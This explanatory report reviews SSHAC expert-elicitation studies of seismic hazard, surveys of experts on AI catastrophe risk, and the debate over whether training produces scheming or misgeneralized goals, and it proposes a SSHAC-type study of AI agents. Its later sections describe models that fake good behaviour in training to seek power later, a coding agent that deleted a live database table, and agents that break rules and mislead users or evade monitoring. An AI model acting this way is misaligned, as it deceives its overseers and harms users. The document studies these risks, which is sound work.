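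Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004) reported in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites (PEGASOS Project)* that, for shaking on rock with a mean frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the 85th percentile of the hazard was about 20 times the 15th. They considered this spread fairly typical where ground motion is so uncertain, and noted that the ratio had been 30 at Yucca Mountain. Most of the spread arose because the ground-motion experts could not settle whether large Swiss earthquakes would produce weaker shaking than similar earthquakes elsewhere in Europe, as small ones had.

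As at Yucca Mountain, each expert's own uncertainty contributed more to the spread than the differences between experts. Abrahamson and colleagues took this as evidence that each expert had seriously considered other people's views, as evaluators in the process are supposed to do. The same pattern could arise if all the experts had started from the same published equations and overlooked the same alternatives.

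The results also differed from those of earlier studies of the same plants. Abrahamson and colleagues attributed this mainly to the older analysts not properly accounting for the scatter in ground motion. The effect can be large. For example, an earthquake that occurs once in 1,000 years and typically shakes a site at 0.1 g would never produce 0.2 g there if there were no scatter. If one standard deviation of the scatter is a factor of two, the shaking would exceed 0.2 g in 16% of these earthquakes, or about once in 6,300 years. When analysts revised the old calculations to include the scatter, the results were comparable to the new ones.

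Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, did not accept the results. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, Klügel (2005) argued that combining logic trees with SSHAC procedures could greatly overestimate the hazard in regions with few earthquakes. He thought nothing in the method stopped uncertainties from accumulating. He also compared the preliminary results with a set of benchmarks and reported that the results failed every one.

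His worry about accumulation has a basis in arithmetic. Suppose a hazard estimate depends on three independent inputs, and one standard deviation of each is a factor of two. If the distributions are lognormal, the mean hazard is about 2.1 times the median. Adding a fourth input with a standard deviation of a factor of three raises the mean to 3.8 times the median, although nobody's best estimate has changed. If the fourth uncertainty is real, the mean should rise. But if the first three inputs already cover it, the team has counted it twice and the mean is 1.8 times too high.

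Ten scientists replied in the same journal with *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005). They wrote that Klügel had misunderstood the role of uncertainty in a hazard analysis. They also argued that his benchmarks were not validation tests but other hazard calculations with different and often questionable assumptions, so his different answers had no particular significance. They complained that he had published his criticism before readers could see the PEGASOS report. Budnitz, Cornell and Morris (2005), three members of the original SSHAC committee, published a separate comment on his paper.

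Musson and colleagues were right that a second calculation cannot validate the first, since a disagreement between them does not show which is wrong. Validation needs observations. But this doesn't answer the worry about double counting, which a reviewer can only settle by checking whether any two branches represent the same uncertainty. The extreme curves at Savannah River had already shown that badly constrained inputs can inflate a mean. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Klügel worked for a plant that would have to deal with the results, and Abrahamson, Coppersmith and Toro, who signed the reply, had also written the PEGASOS report.

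### The regulator and the refined study

The Swiss regulator's own assessment was mainly positive, according to ENSI's *PEGASOS*. (ENSI replaced HSK as the regulator in 2009.) The regulator used the results to require further earthquake protection at the plants, and suggested refinements that might reduce the large spread. The operators then carried out the follow-up project. *PEGASOS Refinement Project* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) summarises its results, which the operators' association, swissnuclear, submitted to the regulator at the end of 2013.

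The review took much longer than ENSI had expected. In April 2015, ENSI accepted the models for ground motion and site response but called the earthquake source model "deficient and not acceptable" (ENSI 2015). The hazard calculation depends on all three models, so ENSI rejected the hazard results as well.

In its written response, swissnuclear (2015) counted 38 comments from reviewers for the regulator, ENSI, some of them favourable. Only six raised significant problems, all with the source model, and five of those were technical rather than procedural. One concern was that large earthquakes, such as the one that struck Basel in 1356, contributed too little to the calculated hazard, and ENSI had the source model adjusted to increase their contribution. ENSI published its own hazard figures from what it called a hybrid model and required the operators to prove in three stages, by the end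 of 2020, that their plants could withstand an extremely unlikely earthquake.

NRC considers it highly unlikely that a regulator will reject a properly conducted study. Yet the Swiss regulator, ENSI, rejected a central part of the refinement project after following it from the start with a team of experienced experts, though it said the project had advanced the state of the art. The participatory review therefore either found the problems too late or failed to get them fixed, but the reviewers did not approve a model merely because they had watched its development.

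Risk analysts at the plants also had some practical difficulties using the results. Klügel (2016), in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA from the perspective of a risk analyst*, wrote that they needed to know how long the shaking would last as well as how strong it would be. Longer shaking can do more damage at the same strength. He recommended that future studies estimate duration and strength together, and that analysts compare the results with physical models of particular earthquakes. A sponsor can avoid the problem with duration by asking the risk analysts what they need before the project plan is final.

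### American reactors after 2011

American plant owners had an easier time with their regulator. In the re-evaluations after Fukushima, owners in the central and eastern states could share one Level 3 model of the region's earthquake sources, while owners in the West commissioned their own studies.

Sharing a regional model avoided another pair of conflicting results for the same reactors. It also removed a check, since the disagreement between Livermore and EPRI had led people to find errors that neither had noticed alone. If the evaluators of a shared model overlook a fault, the mistake affects every plant near that fault, and there may be no second study to reveal the mistake.

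The process has spread beyond American reactors. In 2018 the NRC listed projects in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, and took them as evidence that the process can satisfy different kinds of regulators. Switzerland is an odd example, because ENSI had rejected the refined hazard results three years earlier. More recently, Idaho National Laboratory commissioned a Level 3 study of volcanic hazard at its site. A seven-member Technical Integration team, which included Bebbington, worked on it from 2021 to 2024 (Bebbington, *New Frontiers in Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis*).

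American demand for SSHAC studies may now fall. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance. The NRC proposed one resulting rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, in 2026. The SSHAC process does not appear in the rule's summary of major provisions, and the rule is still a proposal, so it gives no reason to treat the 2018 guidance as withdrawn.

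But the proposal could change who needs a Level 3 study. NRC would divide new power reactors into two tiers and match the investigation of earthquakes and other external hazards to the reactor. Tier 1 reactors would follow the less prescriptive siting rules that now cover test reactors and applications from before 1997. The requirement to address earthquake uncertainty, with an analysis such as PSHA, is in the stricter rules. Unless NRC moves that requirement into the Tier 1 rules, the owner of a Tier 1 reactor might be able to use a much simpler study.

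The NRC has also drafted guidance that would set thresholds for which possible accidents a reactor's design must cover. If the thresholds exclude very rare earthquakes, sponsors may see less reason to pay experts to argue about the far end of the hazard curve.

### A small circle of practitioners

Few people have the experience to run these studies. Coppersmith served on the original committee, helped write the reports on both Swiss studies and NRC's 2018 guidance, and signed the reply to Klügel. Abrahamson worked on both Swiss reports and signed the reply. Bommer signed the reply and helped write the 2018 guidance. When NRC prepared that guidance, it reviewed projects it considered successful and consulted people who had taken part in SSHAC studies. These participants know the practical problems, but they may be less likely than outsiders to question whether the process works.

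None of this shows that anyone biased a result. Experience helps in a study with several workshops and a large logic tree, and an inexperienced panel might miss errors that Coppersmith or Abrahamson would catch. The NRC also asks projects to include some newcomers and tells everyone to disclose conflicts of interest.

The concern is more serious for SSHAC studies than for ordinary research because the evaluators and the review panel decide which interpretations are defensible. People who learned the same methods from each other on earlier projects may share blind spots, and disclosing past collaborations does not remove them. A sponsor could reduce the risk by adding a reviewer who has never worked on a SSHAC study, such as a statistician who tests forecasts in another field.

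### The demand for evidence

Some critics reject the probabilities altogether. In 2017 the geophysicists Francesco Mulargia and Robert Geller and the statistician Philip Stark argued that PSHA lacks a sound empirical basis because nobody has validated it with objective tests. In 2003 Stark and another statistician, David Freedman, had written of earthquake forecasts that, without tests against relevant data, "there is little reason to believe the probability estimates".

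Engineering geologists had raised related objections before SSHAC published its rules. The Association of Engineering Geologists (1993), in comments to the NRC, wrote that there was little sound basis for putting statistical uncertainty on expert opinions. It gave the example of calculating the risk of a volcanic eruption in Houston from the worldwide rate of eruptions and the surface area of the Earth. The result is easy to calculate but meaningless, because Houston's geology does not produce volcanoes. The association also feared that opponents of a reactor would hire experts with more alarming opinions than the owner's. It thought money would be better spent studying eastern geology than quantifying what people did not know about it.

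A SSHAC study avoids the Houston mistake if its evaluators do their job of justifying each earthquake source from the geology. The rules also make it harder to win by hiring extreme experts, because proponents do not set the weights. But neither safeguard provides the missing tests.

The association's alternative was to design for the largest earthquake that the geology could reasonably support, whatever its probability. This also requires judgments about probability. Under the rules at the time, a fault counted as a possible source only if it had moved within the past 35,000 years, or repeatedly within the past 500,000. The association acknowledged that this definition was probabilistic and amounted to a statement of acceptable risk.

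### Testing hazard forecasts

Suppose a study estimates that some level of shaking at a plant has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, and engineers then watch the site for ten years. If the estimate is right, there is a 99.9% chance that they will see no such shaking. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the chance is still 99%, so they would learn almost nothing from ten years without such shaking about which frequency is right. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of seeing no such shaking would fall below 5% only after about 30,000 years. For the mean estimate at Yucca Mountain, reaching the same threshold would take about 200 million years.

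Pooling many sites makes a test possible for less rare shaking. If shaking above some level has a yearly frequency λᵢ at site i, and instruments have recorded there for tᵢ years, the expected number of sites that have felt it at least once is

Σᵢ (1 − exp(−λᵢtᵢ))

Analysts can compare the number of sites expected to feel a given level of shaking with the number that actually felt it. The table shows the expected numbers for 690 sites with ten years of records each.

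| Forecast frequency at each site | Expected at one site | Expected at 690 sites | Expected at 690 sites if the true frequency is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 475 a year | 0.021 | 14.4 | 131 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.001 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million a year | 0.00001 | 0.0069 | 0.069 |

If the sites were independent and a forecast of 1 in 475 were right, the count would usually fall between about 8 and 21. If the true frequency were twice as high, the count would be about 28, so the test could detect even a twofold error. For a forecast of 1 in 10,000, it could detect a tenfold error but probably not a twofold one. At 1 in a million, the analysts would expect no events whether the forecast was right or ten times too low. The test therefore can't reliably detect errors at the low frequencies that matter most to reactor owners.

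Mak and Schorlemmer (2016) carried out a test of this kind in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps*. They examined four versions of the national hazard maps USGS published between 1996 and 2014. For California, they used 690 recording stations, each with at least five years of apparently complete records, and nearly 100,000 measurements from 1,775 earthquakes. The central and eastern states had too few instruments, so they estimated the shaking there from reports the public had submitted to a USGS website.

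For peak acceleration, the observations were generally consistent with the forecasts in both regions. For slower shaking, with a period of one second, they also agreed with the forecasts in the central and eastern states, but California had less shaking than the maps forecast. The newer maps matched the Californian records better, but many of the records already existed when USGS produced the 2014 version, which weakens the match as evidence of better forecasting.

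Mak and Schorlemmer considered Stark and Freedman's view extreme, and their own results show that analysts can test earthquake hazard forecasts and that some pass. But a pooled test can only judge a region as a whole. A map that overstates the hazard in northern California and understates it in the south could pass because the errors cancel out. The stations are also not independent, because one large earthquake can shake hundreds of them at once. This makes the count more variable than the simple calculation assumes, so an error is harder to detect. Analysts could use only stations far enough apart to be independent, but they would have to discard much of the data, and nobody knows exactly how far is enough.

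The test also covered only the mean hazard. A SSHAC study's distribution expresses how unsure the experts are about one fixed but unknown frequency, and observing what happens at a site does not show whether they were too confident or not confident enough. The national maps were USGS forecasts, not Level 3 site studies, so their success is weak evidence on whether workshops and review panels improve an estimate.

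Analysts can also test a model's components separately, comparing a ground-motion equation with new recordings and an earthquake rate with the next decade's catalogue. Mak and Schorlemmer thought a full evaluation needed both kinds of test. For a reactor site, component tests may be the only practical ones. Such tests could have exposed the poor fit of AE5's model to eastern recordings without anyone waiting for a damaging earthquake. They are much less useful for a large earthquake that the region has never recorded, the case that divided the Swiss ground-motion experts.

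## How far AI researchers disagree about deception and misgeneralization

Researchers have often asked AI experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but seldom about deception or goal misgeneralization in particular. Most published figures give the chance that AI will kill many people or destroy civilisation by any route, such as a deceptive AI system, a terrorist who designs a virus with an AI system's help, or a faulty program that brings down a power grid. Two experts can therefore give the same figure for catastrophe and disagree completely about deception.

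### A Delphi study of 272 experts

In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 AI risks. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

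Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, and a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and then assuming that companies and governments would adopt pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

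One of the 24 risks was AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, and 125 of the experts claimed expertise in it. The definition gave goal misgeneralization as a possible cause and deception as a possible behavior. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 9% with the safeguards and about 17% without them.

These are the most direct survey figures on deception and misgeneralization, but they combine the two with reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well. The experts also estimated how much harm such systems would cause, not how often they would appear. An expert who thinks deception will be common but easy to catch could give the same low figure as one who thinks it will be very rare.

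The study's definition of "dangerous capabilities" also includes deception. The average for that category was 21.5% without new safeguards and 12% with them. The category is broader still, because it includes the misuse of AI to build weapons.

The experts' answers appear to vary widely around the average of 21.5%. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty in that average, not the range of individual answers. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, an interval that wide implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 26 points. Since nobody could answer below zero, a spread that large around 21.5% means that many experts gave low figures and some gave very high ones.

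Saeri and colleagues confirmed that the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. The experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The researchers concluded that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements but does not resolve them, and suggested that adversarial collaboration might do better. They set a numerical test of consensus for some other questions but not for the severity of harm, so the study does not establish whether the estimates of catastrophe converged.

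The study's format may have limited how far the experts' estimates converged. Experts could read each other's comments and change their answers, but nobody had to defend an estimate under questioning. To save time, the researchers filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. They also warned that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may worry about those risks more than other experts do.

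### Forecasts of wider harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute also surveyed superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions) and members of the public.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the experts' median estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one where it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

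| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

None of these figures measures deception or misgeneralization separately. When respondents described the smaller event, they most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Many also cited AI-enabled deception as a cause of future cybercrime losses, but they meant people using AI to deceive others, through deepfakes and personalised scams.

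The institute had tried harder to change people's minds in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and experts put it at 12%. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. They often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

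### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants.

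The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

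The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

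The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and concentrated on those that could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Finding one would worry the sceptics, who gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory, while years of progress without such a finding would reassure the concerned group. But the participants' own estimates implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

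An example from the project shows why even an informative question has so little effect. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some warning sign before 2030 at 20%. If the sign appears, the sceptic's estimate of the risk more than triples to 3.4%, which is still far below 20%. If it doesn't appear, the estimate falls to 0.4%.

The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants mostly chose questions about research on aligning AI with human goals, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that research that settled one group's questions would often fail to persuade the other. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers thought people were more likely to take a peer's change of mind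 as a sign of new evidence than to defer to it.

### A six-step estimate and its reviewers

Some of the widest differences appeared among reviewers of a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six steps:

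- It becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically in the world (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power and cause great damage (65%).
- They go on to disempower humanity (40%).
- This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

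The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI. Others gave 0.4%, 9% and 65%. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of nearly four million. Some of this gap comes from multiplying the steps together, because two people who differ by a factor of three on each of six steps end up 729 times apart. To end up four million times apart, they would have to differ by an average factor of more than 12 per step.

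The third step comes closest to misgeneralization, since a system might seek power because it learned the wrong goal. None of the six probabilities is for deception itself. The reviewers wrote separately, so the exercise recorded their disagreement but did nothing to reduce it.

### Sources of the spread

Some of the spread comes from different definitions. The Delphi experts' figure for 2030 is 17%, compared with LEAP's 1% for rapid progress and a figure about 200 times smaller than the Delphi one for slow progress. But a catastrophe in the Delphi study could be a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, while LEAP's required about 800 million deaths. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while LEAP's figures are medians. These differences make the gap between 17% and 1% poor evidence that the two panels disagree.

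Even the organisers can misstate what they asked. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's early report on the panel, presented forecasts as being about AI progress when they were about how panel members would later judge that progress. The organisers revised the report after criticism from readers.

People can also agree on what an AI system did and still disagree about whether it is evidence of misalignment. One Delphi participant described a coding agent that had deleted a table from a company's live database. This participant counted the case as an AI system pursuing its own goal, because the deletion served a subtask that the agent had set itself and that its users did not want. Another participant argued that any harm comes from human values in the model, not from goals of its own.

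Researchers disagree in a similar way about what experiments show. One participant took a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as proof that recent models lie in pursuit of their goals. A sceptic could accept that the models lied and still doubt that they would do so outside a scenario designed to elicit lies. That sceptic would need evidence of how often models deceive people in ordinary use, which another staged test would not provide.

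Prior beliefs also contribute to the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from the history of species. Humans have often driven less intelligent animals to extinction, including large mammals on most continents, and this group expected much more capable AI to put humans in the animals' position. They were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Both starting points are analogies, and neither is evidence about how a particular training method affects a model's goals.

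The two groups made similar forecasts of AI capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about the consequences. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still require people. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450.

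Expectations about capability can also change the shape of an expert's distribution. One Delphi participant expected many narrow systems, each with a limited goal such as profit or user engagement, to cause many moderate failures, and so put less weight on the extremes than someone who imagined a single superintelligent system that would either be aligned or cause a disaster. Another participant extrapolated from tests of how long a task AI can complete, and expected that by 2030 models would handle work that takes a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. This participant thought a misaligned model could then attack critical infrastructure.

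Participants also disagreed about safeguards. One thought pragmatic measures would reduce the risk by only a relatively small amount. Another had more hope for methods that detect or contain a scheming model, but expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI development. In the LEAP survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

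The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 was five times higher under rapid progress, and the Delphi estimate for misalignment was roughly half as high with safeguards. If both effects applied to the 2023 groups, they would account for a factor of about ten, but the groups' medians differed by a factor of 167. The comparison is crude because the surveys asked about different outcomes, but it suggests that a large gap would remain even if the groups agreed on the pace of progress and on safeguards.

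### One gap under three questions

The 2023 groups answered several versions of the question, so the effect of the wording is visible in a single pair of medians.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 points |
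| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people very unhappy within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Everyone had the same written definition of an existential catastrophe, so confusion over terms can't explain the factor of 167. The definition was strict enough to exclude a takeover by an AI system that left a few million people alive in a productive economy.

Lowering the threshold to the death of 60% of humanity cuts the ratio by a factor of five but widens the difference in percentage points. A regulator who adds up expected deaths would care about the percentage-point difference, while a researcher who wants to know how differently two people see the world might prefer the ratio.

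Most of the disagreement disappears when the question covers 1,000 years and a broader list of outcomes. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the millennium, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. That is still about 19 times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, so the broader list must matter as well as the longer period. The groups had agreed all along that AI could eventually do great harm, but they disagreed about how soon and how completely.

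People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree on policy. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

### Does training favour deceptive goals?

The technical dispute over deception is narrower in scope than any of these surveys. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the possible mechanism in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) and called it deceptive alignment. Carlsmith examined it at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He studied scheming, a specific kind of deception in which a model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

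Suppose a company trains a model to give sound financial advice, but the model ends up wanting to maximise one firm's share price over the next thirty years. If it understands that it is in training, and that bad advice would lead the developers to change its goal, it has a reason to give sound advice until after release. A model that wanted to give sound advice would behave the same way during training, so developers who reward behaviour would reward both models equally.

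The same reasoning applies to many long-term goals, while only a few goals match what the developers intended. According to this argument, the model will probably end up with one of the other goals unless something in training favours the intended ones. Carlsmith did not think anyone could count these goals precisely, but he gave the argument some weight. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use current methods to train goal-directed models that understand their own situation.

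Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected the argument in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Suppose a network learns from ten pictures, each of a cat or a dog, and must then label ten more. There are 1,024 ways to label the new pictures, all consistent with the first ten, and only one is right. Someone who counted the possibilities would expect the network to do no better than chance. With enough examples, real networks do far better, because training does not choose at random among the rules that fit. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

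Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training seems to favour simple rules, so the count should give simple rules more weight. A simple rule that separates cats from dogs then outweighs the vast number of arbitrary ones, and the argument no longer predicts that learning fails, but it may still predict deception. A deceptive model could have a very simple goal and work out from that goal why it should behave well, whereas an honest one needs an accurate representation of what people want, which may be complicated.

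This reply has weaknesses. A model trained on a large amount of human writing has already learned a good deal about what people want, so an honest goal may add little complexity. A deceptive model has to keep working out how to behave, and training may favour a model that gets the same result more directly. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network stores its goal in a separate part, where training could put almost any goal.

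Their picture example refutes the simple counting argument, but it does not show that goals will generalize as intended, because the new pictures resemble the old ones. A model in use may meet situations that its training never included, such as a real chance to act unnoticed, and good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of how it will behave in those situations.

Goal misgeneralization requires fewer assumptions than scheming. The model doesn't have to know that it is in training or plan anything. Two goals only have to coincide in the training data. In one video game, an agent learned to run to the end of each level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Optimists can answer that such a model doesn't hide its mistake, so developers can find it by testing and correct it with more varied training. But developers can vary only the features they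 have thought of. A researcher could reasonably consider misgeneralization likely and scheming very unlikely, but the Delphi study combined the two in one category and so could not record that view.

The two published estimates of the probability of scheming, Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, differ by a factor of 250. Part of the gap could arise because Carlsmith assumes that developers train a particular kind of model, while Belrose and Pope wrote about future AI systems in general. If Belrose and Pope gave that assumption a 50% chance, and thought scheming impossible without it, their estimate under Carlsmith's conditions would be 0.2%, still 125 times lower than his. To explain the whole gap, they would have to give the assumption a chance of only 0.4%. Most of the gap therefore seems to be a disagreement about which goals training favours, and nobody has yet measured that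 for models capable of scheming.

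## Setting up a SSHAC-type study of AI failures

Nobody appears to have published a study of AI risk that follows the SSHAC process, although AI researchers have borrowed other ideas from the nuclear industry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals based on nuclear liability law, accident and near-miss reporting, and the principle that developers must show that a risk is below a set threshold. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. They concluded that researchers should use the Delphi method and other structured ways of questioning experts more often.

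The closest existing work comes from SaferAI, which builds numerical models of AI risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite the nuclear industry as a precedent for using expert judgment. But they collect the judgments with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi method. They have tested their approach in depth only on cyberattacks. A SSHAC-type study of deception and goal misgeneralization would need its own design, starting with the question the experts would answer.

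### A question that evidence could answer

Such a study could ask, "In how many of every million tasks will this system take a forbidden action and then mislead its user about it?" "Will AI deceive us?" would be too vague, because one expert might answer it with today's chatbots in mind and another with a future system that seizes power. The project plan would have to define each part of the more specific question, as in this invented example.

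| Part of the question | Definition |
|---|---|
| System | One named version of a coding agent, including its tools and the software around it |
| Training | Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for code that passes tests, followed by the developer's documented safety training |
| Deployment | Work on customers' software, with permission to edit code but not to change access rights, under the developer's standard monitoring |
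| Period | The first twelve months after release |
| Outcome | The agent breaks a written rule and gives the user a false or misleading account, in the judgment of two investigators who have the complete log |

The outcome is defined by the agent's behavior, which investigators can read in a log, because they can't observe its goals. An agent that lost track of what it had done would also give a false account, so the investigators need a way to separate deception from error. They could rerun the task many times and see whether the false account appears mainly when a true account would reveal that the agent broke the rule.

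Goal misgeneralization needs a separate count because an agent with the wrong goal may openly report everything it did. The 2026 Delphi study did not count it separately.

The question also leaves out harm. Just as a hazard curve describes shaking and not damage, an AI study could estimate how often an agent deceives its users and leave the consequences to a second model. This would keep disagreements about power grids or pandemics separate from disagreements about training.

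A developer might add safeguards after reading a draft of the AI report, whereas a seismic hazard report does not change the earthquakes. Beard and colleagues noted that assessing a risk can change it, and they generally assumed that people would go on reducing risks about as much as before. The AI study would have to specify precisely which safeguards it assumes. Otherwise, two evaluators could give different frequencies because they imagined different monitoring.

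Evaluators probably can't justify more precision than a factor of ten. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts can estimate a power network's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. The paper recommends estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The evaluators could put weights on 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 deceptions per million tasks. If they can't defend any weights, the sponsor may need something other than a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that policymakers have other tools for handling uncertainty.

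### People with a stake in the answer

One proponent might argue that an agent trained on long tasks will learn to hide its rule-breaking, because hidden violations earn the same reward as honest work. Another might argue that training mostly produces models that do what people want. A company engineer might argue that monitoring stops nearly all the remaining failures. The resource experts would include the people who trained the system, the researchers who tested it and the staff who investigate incidents.

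The evaluators should include a machine-learning researcher, a security engineer, a statistician and someone who understands how companies behave under pressure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a developer will take a system offline within a day if the case for its safety fails. Anyone who puts a probability on this claim has to forecast whether executives will accept the cost.

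*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly says that a panel on biological risks needs people who understand weapons and defences as well as people who can interpret test results. Few people know both AI and the field at risk, according to a workshop of 22 experts described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The organisers could recruit an experienced SSHAC practitioner, a university AI researcher and a security auditor for the review panel.

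Many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that make them, and often own shares. A finding that the models frequently deceive could cost these employees money. The NRC accepts some conflicts of interest as long as everyone discloses them, but disclosure seems too weak when an evaluator's savings depend on the result. The study could let employees and shareholders appear as proponents or resource experts but bar them from serving as evaluators or reviewers.

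Researchers whose grants depend on concern about AI have the opposite incentive, so the organisers should ask about funding as well as shares. The workshop participants also thought that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. This rule would exclude some of the firms that test models. Former employees who have sold their shares could fill some of the gaps.

Every evaluator in a SSHAC study has access to all the data, but an AI developer controls the training records, the usage logs and the unreleased models. The sponsor would need a signed agreement on access before recruiting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already tests models before release, so such access is possible. If the developer withholds a record, the evaluators should say so in the report and consider what it might have shown, rather than treat its absence as evidence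 of good behavior.

A SSHAC report must let readers reproduce the calculation, but publishing details of how an AI agent evaded monitoring could help someone misuse it. Jackson and colleagues describe support for tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the general findings and trusted technical bodies get the sensitive details. The AI study could publish every branch, weight and reason, but show the underlying logs only to the reviewers and a government institute. Workshop participants also suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a danger before they have fixed it.

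### Who could commission the study

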